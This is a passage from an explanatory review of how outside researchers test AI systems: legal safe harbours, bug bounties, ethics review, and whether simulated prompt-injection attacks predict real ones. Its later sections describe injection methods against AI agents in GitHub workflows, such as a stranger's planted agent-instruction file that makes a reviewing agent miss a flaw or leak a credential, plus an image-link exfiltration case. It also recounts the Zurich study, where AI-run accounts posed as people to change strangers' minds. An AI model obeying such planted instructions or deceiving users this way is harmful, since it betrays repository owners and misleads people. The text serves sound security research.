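Longpre and colleagues attach duties to the safe harbour, most of them borrowed from existing rules for security research. A tester must stay within the systems the company has opened to testing. She must not violate anyone's privacy, disrupt the service, destroy data or spoil the product for other users. She reports what she finds promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. (Whether she should then publish a working attack is a separate dispute.)

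Company policies make some of these duties more specific. OpenAI's security bounty rules limit researchers to their own accounts unless the company authorises otherwise. Anthropic's disclosure terms, in force until May 2026, allowed researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it existed.

The researcher studying the email assistant can follow all these rules if she buys two subscriptions and attacks only her own mailbox. The test ends when the assistant forwards an invented secret to an address she controls. She doesn't try the attack on a colleague, even a willing one. If someone else's message turns up, she stops at once, reports it and deletes every copy.

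These precautions address much of the objection to live testing, because they keep other people's correspondence out of the experiment and leave the vendor's real filters in place. There is still a slight risk to the provider's other customers, and the invented mailbox is still tidier than a real one.

The duty to stop fits some studies better than others. Nasr and colleagues could have proved that ChatGPT leaked personal details by finding a single phone number, but they needed thousands more outputs to show how often it did so. A strict rule to stop at the first sign of other people's data would have ended the project before they could measure this. Security researchers wrote that rule with broken accounts in mind, where one exposed record usually proves the flaw exists. For memorised data, a better rule might let researchers count the leaks but keep as little of the text as possible.

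### Which proposals companies have adopted

OpenAI moved first, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, as the authors noted in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Other developers were slower. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) looked at a wider group of AI vendors and found that 44% had policies that did not mention AI, while another 39% either dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive them.

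The biggest advance in the legal safe harbour came in January 2026, when HackerOne (2026), a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other organisations, introduced a standard version for AI research. An organisation that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and to take no legal action against it. The organisation also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if third parties bring claims.

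The accompanying guidance, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures as well as ordinary security testing. It agrees with Longpre and colleagues that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and cannot withdraw protection afterwards merely because it disagrees with the researcher. The guidance lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* and *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, among the recommendations it follows.

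HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour, which covers conventional security research, by default in new programmes, but organisations have to opt in to the AI version. Opting in does not widen the list of systems that researchers may test, so a company could display the badge and still keep its most important model off the list.

The safe harbour also applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. Suppose a small firm sells the email assistant but rents the model from a large developer, and the assistant can also read Slack messages. The firm can authorise an attack on its assistant, but not on the developer's or Slack's servers, which the same test may reach. This is a serious gap for research on agents, because agents depend on other companies' services to be useful.

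In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that accepts some problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers prompt injection when an attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent and make it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time. Researchers must use their own test accounts as victims and must not endanger real accounts, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. Rewards reach $7,500, at OpenAI's discretion, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

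This comes close to officially permitting the two-subscription experiment, if the assistant is OpenAI's. To meet the 50% threshold, the researcher has to repeat the attack, which is in tension with a duty to stop once she has proved that the flaw exists. Repetition does little harm when both mailboxes are hers. The threshold could also exclude some important flaws, because an attacker who can email a million people would be satisfied with a much lower success rate.

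OpenAI's public bounty programme does not cover jailbreaks. The company sometimes runs private bounties for particular dangers, such as its *Bio Bug Bounty*, which requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is easy to defend when a successful jailbreak might help someone make a biological weapon, but it also lets the company control what the public learns, which supporters of independent testing wanted to avoid.

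Research outside a bounty's scope may still be allowed. Under the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, which predate the safety programme, jailbreaks earn no payment, but the safe harbour covers research on model behaviour that follows the policy. Researchers must keep a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days, though this is not a firm deadline.

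Anthropic's old terms were narrower and excluded adversarial testing of its models, although the company welcomed jailbreak reports at a separate address. They also protected only researchers whom Anthropic judged, "in our sole determination", to have acted in good faith, two years after Longpre and colleagues had objected to such wording. The programme also included HackerOne's older safe harbour, under which the company should not decide this alone, so researchers faced two incompatible standards. Anthropic replaced the programme with a new bug bounty in May 2026.

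Where no safe harbour applies, the terms of service remain the starting point, and they vary a good deal. In 2024 Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests and adversarial attacks if researchers disclosed their findings, while Midjourney threatened to seek compensation from users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money. One company's permission also does not override another's terms. OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, requires anyone who tests connectors built on the Model Context Protocol to obey the terms of every third party involved.

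The technical safe harbour has made the least progress. HackerOne's announcement does not include a promise to keep researchers' accounts open. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still recommended that companies protect legitimate testers from suspension as well as from lawsuits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), published in September, suggests writing a legal safe harbour into the agreement between a developer and its evaluator. That would help an invited evaluator report unwelcome findings, but a researcher who subscribes to the products and tests them uninvited has no such agreement.

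The flaw report now exists as a website called FLARE-AI, which MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes as a working demonstration. A user fills in a form, and the site produces a standard, machine-readable report. The user can then send it to developers, government agencies, incident databases or an independent body such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The recipient can coordinate repairs among several vendors. Existing organisations can therefore do part of the proposed coordination centre's work.

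### What the law allows

A company's promise matters because researchers cannot be sure what US law allows. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access granted, and violators can be sued or criminally charged. A paying customer is clearly allowed to use the email assistant, but it is less clear whether she exceeds her access by making it do something the terms forbid. Longpre and colleagues describe the legal analysis as complex. They note that OpenAI, while seeking to have a copyright case dismissed, alleged that the *New York Times* had in effect hacked its model by investigating it.

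In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the act. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, design the work to harm nobody, and use the results mainly for security or safety. The experiment with two subscriptions seems to qualify, but the policy covers only prosecutions, so a company can still sue.

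The policy may not cover all AI research either. Someone who tests whether a chatbot discriminates against job applicants is looking for a flaw, but not obviously a security flaw. HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI, but CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that no such guidance had appeared by early 2026. HackerOne presented its own safe harbour partly as a substitute for that guidance.

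Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption for work on AI trustworthiness. They were refused in 2024, but the Copyright Office's reasoning helped them. It concluded that prompt injection, jailbreaks, opening a new account after a ban, and getting round a limit on the number of requests do not by themselves break such a lock. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose account comes from lawyers involved in the case, warns that other techniques may still be unlawful under Section 1201. These four methods could also create liability under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The next regular review of exemptions is due in 2027.

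State legislatures have since begun to regulate AI, with little direct effect on researchers. In August, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the disclosure-policy project Disclose.io, examined ten bills from seven states. California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut had each enacted one by then. The bills impose duties on large developers, such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. None of them creates an offence for researchers or gives them a safe harbour.

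Disclose.io worries that requiring developers to plan against catastrophic cyberattacks may indirectly lead them to train their models to refuse more security questions, including those from people with permission to test a system. The project labels this an inference, and developers were already refusing such requests before the bills existed. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond it, which excludes authorised tests, but that definition does not oblige a developer to let its model help with them.

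The European Union has put more of the burden on companies. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the final version requires developers who sign it to have independent external evaluations of their models that pose systemic risk, with exemptions. A voluntary code cannot change member states' anti-hacking laws, so anyone testing uninvited still has to check them.

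Compulsory evaluation would address the complaint that companies judge their own products, provided that the evaluators are independent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that, at a minimum, evaluators should keep full control over what they write, disclose conflicts of interest, and accept no payment that depends on the result.

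## What ethics review demands of experiments on live systems

Researchers who attack only their own accounts on a live system avoid most of the consent problem. But some questions seem to require subjects who don't know about the experiment, such as whether software reviewers would notice a sabotaged contribution, or whether AI-written arguments change strangers' minds. Supporters of simulation and live testing first disagree about whether the benefits of such an experiment can ever justify it.

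### Benefits against rights

Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, compare two approaches to ethical questions. Consequentialist ethics judges an action by its results. In the version they use, the right action produces the most wellbeing overall, so a large gain for many people can outweigh a loss for a few. Rights-based (deontological) ethics starts from what people owe one another. Here they follow Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may treat another person merely as a means to an end.

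In one of their scenarios, a company uses AI to match job applicants with employers, and many people suspect the system of racial and gender bias. Thieves steal the model and every past application and post them online, where a research group obtains a copy. Many applicants then ask for every copy to be deleted, and the public ones disappear. The researchers could use their copy to find out whether the system is biased and how to fix it.

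On the consequentialist analysis, the researchers should study the data, because the theft has already done its harm and a fairer system would help far more people in future than the study would upset. The rights-based analysis rules this out because the applicants have asked for their data to be deleted, and the researchers would have to keep it even after publishing, in case the company challenged their results. Future applicants have a right to fair treatment, but that doesn't entitle anyone to use the victims' private records to secure it. The researchers also couldn't ask the victims for consent without first searching the stolen files for contact details.

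Kohno and colleagues simplify the scenario so that the two answers conflict. They assume, for example, that anyone who loses a place under the fairer system finds another job they want. They also set aside milder versions of both theories. Some consequentialists follow rules that produce the best results over many cases, and such a rule might forbid secret experiments because those experiments destroy trust. Some rights-based thinkers let a more pressing duty override another.

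The paper is meant to help conference reviewers notice when they disagree because they are using different frameworks. It recommends neither framework, and it warns researchers not to choose one because it justifies a plan they have already made. That warning matters most for consequentialist arguments about live experiments, because the person estimating the benefits usually wants to run the study.

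### Flawed patches for Linux

The first of the two best-known recent disputes helped shape the rules that AI researchers now face, though neither dispute involved attacks on AI systems. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches (code changes) to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, to find out whether an outsider could slip a vulnerability into an open-source project. They sent five patches in all from two fake accounts, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

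The best defence of the study is that real attackers could try the same thing, and that maintainers who expect a bad patch will look harder for it. But the researchers took up the maintainers' time and put the kernel's security at some risk without asking anyone in the project.

*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the researchers had not realised they were experimenting on people. They consulted their university's institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research on human subjects, only when advised to during peer review. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research. That decision is hard to understand, since the researchers got their results by interacting with maintainers. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading security conference, accepted the researchers'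 paper.

The dispute broke out in April 2021, when a separate Minnesota project for finding bugs automatically annoyed Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases. He asked the community to stop accepting the university's patches and to review all its earlier ones. The Linux Foundation and its technical advisory board asked the researchers to disclose every flawed patch and withdraw the paper. The researchers apologised and withdrew it. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reported the board's finding that none of the flawed code had reached the main kernel. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota apologised for the extra work that its "inappropriately designed" project had caused.

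The experiment may have been unacceptable even though no flaw got through. Kohno and colleagues distinguish judging an action by what happened from judging it by what was likely to happen, and a safe outcome counts in the experiment's favor only on the first view. Even on that view, the experiment did substantial harm. Kernel developers had to recheck years of contributions, and honest contributors at Minnesota came under suspicion because of their colleagues' work.

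The researchers could probably have used a better design by asking the project's leaders for permission, keeping individual reviewers unaware, and telling the reviewers afterwards. The leaders could then have stopped any bad patch that a reviewer approved. This resembles the Menlo Report's provision for a service provider to consent on behalf of its users. A strict rights-based critic would still object to deceiving the reviewers, but someone responsible for the kernel would have weighed the risk. The advisory board proposed writing a best-practice guide with researchers, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*.

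### AI comments on Reddit

On 26 April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had experimented on its members. The moderators had learned of the study only after it ended. Over several months, the researchers had used AI-run accounts to post more than a thousand comments, to test whether AI could change people's minds on contentious topics. The accounts posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The AI also tailored its arguments to members' posting histories, according to BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors*.

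The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they argued that the topic's importance to society made it "crucial to conduct a study of this kind". This consequentialist defence has some force, because people may respond differently when they know they are arguing with a machine, and a real propagandist would not warn them.

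The moderators replied that the experiment was neither necessary nor novel, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on people who had not consented. The two studies were not equivalent, because a downloaded copy cannot show whether a comment would change someone's mind in a live argument. But the Zurich researchers still had to explain why the extra knowledge was worth the deception, and why the deception had to include posing as a survivor of sexual assault. On a rights-based view, anyone who confided in the supposed survivor was wronged, whether or not the exchange changed their mind.

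Unlike the Minnesota team, the Zurich researchers had been warned by an ethics committee. It told them the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish their results, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

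The study turned out badly by the researchers' own standard, because the forum's members were harmed and the public did not get most of the promised benefit. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but they did not want it to discredit all experiments on online platforms.

### The USENIX Security rules for 2026

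In 2025, USENIX Security, another leading security conference, began requiring every paper to discuss ethics, although authors did not have to follow the details of its guidelines precisely. For 2026, it requires a one-page appendix with a stakeholder analysis, unless the authors justify another approach.

The analysis must also cover companies, society and the research team, and describe both the harms the authors reduced and those they could not reduce. Under the rules, a violation of rights is a harm even when nobody suffers a tangible loss, so authors cannot call a secret experiment harmless just because nobody lost money.

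*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* suggests listing the stakeholders twice, once when setting the project's aims and again when planning the methods in detail, while the list can still change the design. It separates direct stakeholders, such as the operators of the system, from indirect ones, such as its users. Attackers belong on the list too, because they may use the results. For the email assistant tested with two subscriptions, the analysis might begin like this:

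| Who | Effect of the test | Effect of publication | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Computing costs, staff time spent on alarms | Urgent repairs, bad publicity | Send few requests and report the flaw first |
| Other customers | Disruption if the service slows down | Attacks before the vendor finishes a repair | Limit the test and delay publication |
| Users of rival assistants | None | Attacks on products with the same weakness | Warn the other vendors |
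| The research team | Loss of accounts | Legal threats | Take advice and let junior members decline |
| Attackers | None | A new method | Decide separately how much detail to release |

Authors must separately justify doing the research and publishing it. In the table, the test threatens few people, while publication could expose every user of several products. In the Zurich study, the greater harm probably came from the experiment, and it could not be justified on the grounds that publishing the results might do little further harm. USENIX tells authors to accept that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to do the research, or not to publish it once it is finished.

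Before running a live test without informed consent, researchers must analyse what could go wrong for the provider and for other users of the service. They must look for ways to reduce even small risks, including smaller experiments and alternative methods that are harder to carry out. The 2026 rules also require them to state which risks remained and why they could not remove them. The researcher with the email assistant would therefore have to explain why her mock company was not enough. She can do so if she needs to study the vendor's filters and nobody outside the company can copy them.

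A team that breaks a provider's terms of service must at least have assessed the risks to itself and concluded that the breach was appropriate. USENIX would like to see the reasons but lets authors omit some or all of them. This protects researchers from incriminating themselves, but makes the decision harder for reviewers to check.

An experiment on a live system needs its own justification even if an earlier study did the same thing, because small differences between studies can matter and the benefit may have shrunk since the first one. In 2023, for example, Nasr and colleagues extracted personal details from ChatGPT, revealing a leak that OpenAI did not know about. A team that repeated the experiment today would copy more people's details and probably learn much less.

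Approval from an IRB is not enough either, because USENIX does not expect such boards to understand security research or know its norms. The Minnesota case supports this. The weakness in the Zurich case was different, because the committee recognised the difficulty but could not insist on changes.

USENIX calls it unethical for researchers to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway, and then write about how others might avoid it. The chairs may reject a paper without full review if its ethics statement is missing or inadequate, or if the appendix has the wrong title.

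### Rules at other conferences

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, ACM CCS, November 2026) examines 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms from the four leading security conferences, and draws on interviews with ten senior and ten junior researchers. As of early 2026, IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and NDSS had research ethics committees. The first two started theirs in 2022, partly because of the Minnesota controversy.

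These committees usually examine only papers that an ordinary reviewer has flagged. One or two members question the authors and make a recommendation, and the conference chairs decide. ACM CCS, the fourth conference, leaves ethical review to the chairs of its subject areas. It does not strictly require IRB approval, but it asks authors to consider more than an IRB would demand. Of the four, only USENIX Security had made an ethics section compulsory for every paper.

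NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, uses a checklist, and several interviewees wanted security conferences to do the same. A checklist is quicker to complete and makes it harder to fail on a technicality. It may work less well for a study like Minnesota's, whose researchers overlooked the people involved and might have ticked the wrong box in good faith.

The differences can affect which research gets published. One interviewee knew of a paper that one of the four conferences had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted.

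### What ethics statements reveal about conduct

Researchers write about ethics more than they used to. Hantke and colleagues searched papers from the four conferences between 2000 and 2024 for words connected with ethics. These words were largely absent until the late 2000s but appeared in 22.3% of accepted papers by 2024, ranging from 16.5% at ACM CCS to 28.3% at USENIX Security. The search could not distinguish careful analysis from passing remarks, and some of the growth may come from a larger share of studies with human participants.

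Sri Ramulu and colleagues assessed all 1,154 papers from the same conferences in 2024 by hand and found no discussion of ethics in 839. Of the 116 papers involving human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with about a fifth of the others. Many of the 839 contained proofs or system designs, which may have raised few concerns. Still, the gap suggests that many security researchers associate ethics mainly with surveys and interviews, and would not think of it when an experiment affects people through software they use.

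Research on language models has similar gaps. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacks and defences for language-processing systems, found by searching a large archive of the field for terms such as "backdoor" and "inversion". Of the 80, 41 did not discuss ethics. Only 37% mentioned that someone might misuse the work, and none reported coordinated disclosure.

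The last figure is probably less bad than it looks. Many of the papers tested old models or small ones that the researchers had trained themselves, so there was sometimes no vendor to warn. Some researchers may also have reported flaws without saying so in their papers. But papers on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, did not mention disclosure either. Lent and colleagues also found good practice. One team planted canaries instead of using real secrets, and another kept its attacks away from real-world systems.

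Papers that use language models to carry out attacks mention ethics more often. For *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) followed citations from survey articles to 16 papers describing 15 prototypes, and coded their contents. The papers discussed ethics for 13 of the 15 prototypes, but only one paper mentioned an ethics board. All the prototypes ran in a virtual machine or sandbox, though only 53% of the papers gave details of it. Happe and Cito note that such barriers usually protect the researchers' own equipment and not necessarily anyone else's.

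Some ethics statements did not match the experiments. Singer and colleagues reported that language models using their tool at least partly succeeded in attacking 9 of 10 simulated networks and fully succeeded in 5. In their ethics section, they nevertheless played down the danger on the grounds that the tool had only a few attack capabilities.

Fang and colleagues tried their prototype on about 50 websites, found a vulnerability in one, and could not reach the site's creator. Happe and Cito ask how the team obtained permission to test a site whose creator it could not contact. Even a poor ethics statement is useful here, because it gives outsiders something to question.

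All these counts measure what authors wrote, which may not match what they did. Sri Ramulu and colleagues' interviews with 24 researchers offer some evidence about conduct, although people who agree to discuss research ethics probably care about it more than most. Several interviewees had dropped ideas because they could find no ethical way to pursue them. Counts of published papers leave out abandoned studies, so they may miss some of the best effects of ethical reflection. Conference rules may not have caused these decisions, since many interviewees said they relied on instinct or had learned from their supervisors.

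The compulsory ethics section at USENIX Security had mixed effects. The conference rejected more than a fifth of submissions to its first round in 2025, mainly for lacking the section, according to Hantke and colleagues. More than half of their interviewees said that ethics sections helped them reflect. One had thought about ethics more than for any other conference and now used that analysis as a starting point for new papers. However, two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A strict rule may therefore improve the work of researchers who are willing to think about ethics, but lead others to write boilerplate.

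### Review after the experiment

The most serious objection to conference review is that it comes too late. A committee reads about an experiment only after it is finished, when it may already have hurt someone. The authors can also write a tidy justification for choices they made without much thought. One researcher, who could see only whether the authors had addressed the issues, told Sri Ramulu and colleagues, "I don't think you can determine if the research was done ethically."

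Late review can still influence the next experiment. A researcher who expects to explain her remaining risks has a reason to reduce them during planning if she believes the conference might reject her paper. Partly for this reason, the interviewees in Hantke and colleagues' study generally supported rejecting even important results obtained by unethical means. But rejection cannot undo the harm, and another team may repeat the experiment because it is unaware of the first.

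Kohno and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary paper in which one short section describes an internet scan that crashed insulin pumps in hospitals. A committee could reject the paper, remove the section, or publish everything with a warning. In another version, the researchers knew that their scan might crash machines but ran it anyway to improve their chances of publication, and by luck nothing crashed. A committee that punished only actual harm would accept that paper and encourage the next team to take the same risk.

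Earlier review would address the timing problem. Some researchers have proposed preregistration, in which a team files its plan before starting, as is customary in medicine. Reviewers could then compare the precautions the team promised with those it took. Three of the junior researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted to consult ethics committees at the planning stage. At least four senior researchers thought the committees lacked the time, and two recalled an advice service that had closed because few people used it.

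The Zurich case suggests that early advice also needs to be enforceable, for example through a university rule that no study may begin until the committee agrees. Such a rule would still not affect a team that never applies for review. One interviewee told Hantke and colleagues that the papers with the worst ethical problems tend to come from authors who don't realise that ethics is relevant to their work.

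## Whether simulated attacks work on real systems

USENIX expects researchers who test a live system to explain why a simulation would not have been enough. Whether it would have been enough depends on how closely simulated results match real ones, and researchers disagree about that. Critics say that simulations exaggerate danger by leaving out defences that real systems have, and that they miss attacks that depend on details nobody thought to model.

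### AI agents in GitHub workflows

The critics' main example comes from software development. GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in shared stores called repositories. Its automation service, GitHub Actions, runs a series of steps, called a workflow, when something happens in a repository, such as a stranger reporting a bug or proposing a change. Many workflows now pass these reports and proposals to an AI agent, which sorts the bugs or reviews the code. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) counted roughly 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to just one such agent, Anthropic's.

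An outsider can hide instructions in a bug report, but they do damage only if several conditions are met. The report has to trigger the workflow, and many workflows run only for people the owner has approved. The agent has to receive the report's text, which some workflows don't pass on. The model has to follow the hidden instructions, which newer models often refuse to do. The agent also needs credentials that are useful to an attacker. GitHub's default credential is short-lived and covers a single repository, so stealing it is much less serious than stealing a key to all of a company's code.

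A benchmark such as AgentDojo mainly measures whether the model obeys the attacker's instructions. The critics therefore suspect that many published attacks on these workflows would fail against an ordinary repository. They would prefer detailed reports of individual flaws to success rates. Each report would state the exact model and software versions, who can start the workflow, and which credentials the agent holds. It would also describe failed attempts and what stopped them.

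### From a benchmark score to a real risk

The conditions missing from a benchmark could greatly reduce an attack's success rate in practice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack succeeds in 60% of benchmark attempts. Suppose also that outsiders can trigger the agent in 20% of real workflows, that the agent reads the attacker's text in 70%, and that it holds useful credentials in 30%. Multiplying the four figures gives 2.5%, about a twenty-fourth of the benchmark score.

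This multiplication assumes that the conditions are independent, which is probably false. An owner who lets strangers start the agent may also be careless about credentials, and an agent that sorts strangers' bug reports has to read them. The last column below therefore uses higher invented figures for the workflows that strangers can start.

| Invented figure | Conditions independent | Conditions linked |
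|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds in the benchmark | 60% | 60% |
| Outsider can trigger the agent | 20% | 20% |
| Agent reads the attacker's text | 70% | 95% |
| Agent holds useful credentials | 30% | 60% |
| All four together | 2.5% | 6.8% |

The link between the conditions nearly triples the result. A different link could lower the result, if owners who open their workflows to strangers are more careful with credentials.

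Either answer is an average over many workflows and is a poor guide to any one of them, because strangers either can or can't start the agent in a particular repository. Anyone can read the workflow files in a public repository, so an attacker can look for the exposed ones and ignore the rest. An average of 2.5% across 10,000 workflows would still leave about 250 promising targets.

The calculation also can't correct for an attack that the benchmark misses, because a benchmark success rate of zero makes the product zero, however dangerous the attack is in practice.

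Critics most often cite a data leak disclosed in 2023. An injected instruction made a chat assistant write an image link whose address contained private text from the conversation. When the software displaying the answer automatically requested the image, it sent that text to the attacker's server. The leak happened in this display software, which benchmarks at the time did not simulate.

### GitInject's temporary repositories

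Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test attacks on the real software without attacking anyone else's project. For each run, the program creates a new public repository on GitHub, installs a workflow and submits a contribution containing the attack. GitHub then runs the workflow as it would for any other customer. The program checks what happened, for example whether a credential appeared in a public comment, and deletes the repository.

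The researchers owned every repository and paid for the computing, so they were both the attacker and the victim. The attacks still ran on the live services of GitHub and the AI providers. One attack runs up the repository owner's AI bill, and the researchers estimated its cost from a few runs instead of carrying out a long attack. They did not test another attack because it required sending providers prohibited material, some of it illegal in most countries.

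Researchers tried eleven named attacks on workflows using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, a maker of coding agents. Some attacks applied to several workflows, which made 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and 15 of these succeeded with at least one model. At least one serious attack succeeded against each provider's agent.

The most important weakness involved the file that holds a project's standing instructions for its agent. A stranger can include such a file in a proposed change. The workflow copies the proposal onto a temporary machine, and the agent loads the file as though the project's owner had written it, so the stranger can give instructions to the agent reviewing his code. In one test, Claude read in the file that a separate security team handled a certain kind of check, and it missed a flaw that it had caught when the file was absent.

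Whether a model obeyed the attack text often depended more on where the text appeared than on its content. Excluding the attack on the owner's bill, six of the nine models compared resisted every instruction placed in a bug report or the description of a change. But seven of the nine obeyed equivalent instructions in the configuration file. The two that resisted, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, were the newest models tested from their developers, but the newest Gemini model obeyed. A simulation that put the attack only in the description of a change would have made most of these models look safe.

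Isbarov and colleagues also reproduced a set of attack tasks in AgentDojo and two other simulators, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared the simulators' predictions with what happened on GitHub in 69 matched cases. The attack worked on GitHub in 14 of these cases and failed in the other 55.

| Simulator | Real attacks missed (of 14) | False alarms (of 55) | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 | 8 | 73.9% |
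| InjecAgent | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |

The two simulators with the better overall agreement detected nothing. They scored well only because most of the attacks fail in reality.

Both kinds of error arose because the simulators differed from GitHub's real machines. When GitHub copies a repository's code onto a temporary machine, it can leave a credential in a settings file. A model that obeyed an instruction to look there found the credential on the real machine. It found nothing in the simulators, so they recorded the attack as a failure. In other cases, AgentDojo predicted that stolen data would get out, but on GitHub the sandbox hid the credential or the network blocked the transfer.

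The comparison proves that both kinds of error occur, but its error rates would not hold for attacks in general. The 69 cases come from only ten tasks, tried with several models and two kinds of user request. Isbarov and colleagues chose six of the tasks because they depend on details of a real GitHub machine, and two more because GitHub's defences block them. This selection made large disagreements almost certain. They say that their claim is about the three simulators, "not about simulation as an approach", and that a simulator with a better model of GitHub's machines would narrow the gap.

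Live tests can mislead too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested an attack in which instructions hidden in an error message would make an agent publish unreviewed code as an official release. It worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When the researchers repeated the test from an outsider's account, GitHub never started the workflow. If they had stopped after those runs from the owner's account, they would have reported a serious vulnerability that no outsider could exploit.

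Whether an attack works on a real system also depends on that system's settings. Google's published workflow withholds a repository's secrets from proposals from strangers. The researchers switched it to a mode that supplies those secrets, an option that Google documents with a security warning. Their theft of a Gemini access key depends on that change, so the attack threatens only projects that have chosen the same setting.

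Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their list of attacks is incomplete, providers may have changed their products since the tests, and each attack was run only five times per model. If an attack fails all five times, that is still compatible with a true success rate as high as 43.4%, so it is weak evidence that the model is safe.

Results from one live system don't necessarily apply to another, either. The researchers repeated two attacks on GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both attacks worked on all three platforms when they were placed in the configuration file. When the instructions to steal a credential appeared in the description of a change, they failed every time on GitHub and GitLab but succeeded every time on Hugging Face.

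GitInject is a good argument for testing real software, but it does not justify experimenting on strangers. It also relies partly on simulation. Because a live run usually takes one or two minutes, the program can first refine an attack on a local reconstruction of the agent's prompt, where each attempt takes under five seconds. The researchers then confirm promising attacks on GitHub.

### Finding flaws without running an attack

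Tests in temporary repositories can show that an attack works, but not how many real projects are exposed to it. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, addressed that question with static analysis, which examines code without running it. Their program, TaintAWI, reads a workflow file and traces where text written by a stranger could end up. It reports a problem if that text can reach the instructions of an agent with tools, or if a model's response to the text can influence a later command.

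The program examined 13,392 workflows and flagged 519. The researchers reviewed every report by hand and judged 496 exploitable, 343 of them previously unknown. The critics object that nobody attacked a running copy of these workflows. The paper's 95.6% precision is the share of reports that the researchers judged correct, not the share of attacks that would succeed.

The critics are right about this, but the program does account for some defences. It first found 881 workflows with a dangerous path, then dropped 362 because an effective check, such as a list of approved users, kept strangers out. This is evidence about one of the conditions in the calculation above, and it supports the view that many apparent attacks would fail, although most of the 881 workflows had no such check.

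Wang and colleagues accept that their method overestimates what can happen. A path may exist in the file but be hard to exploit because of a repository's own policies, a missing secret, a workflow that fails to run, or undocumented behaviour in third-party software. The program can also miss flaws, because its list of agents' inputs and outputs is incomplete and its ability to follow complicated scripts is limited. The researchers checked 400 warnings that other tools had given and theirs had not, and found 13 real flaws.

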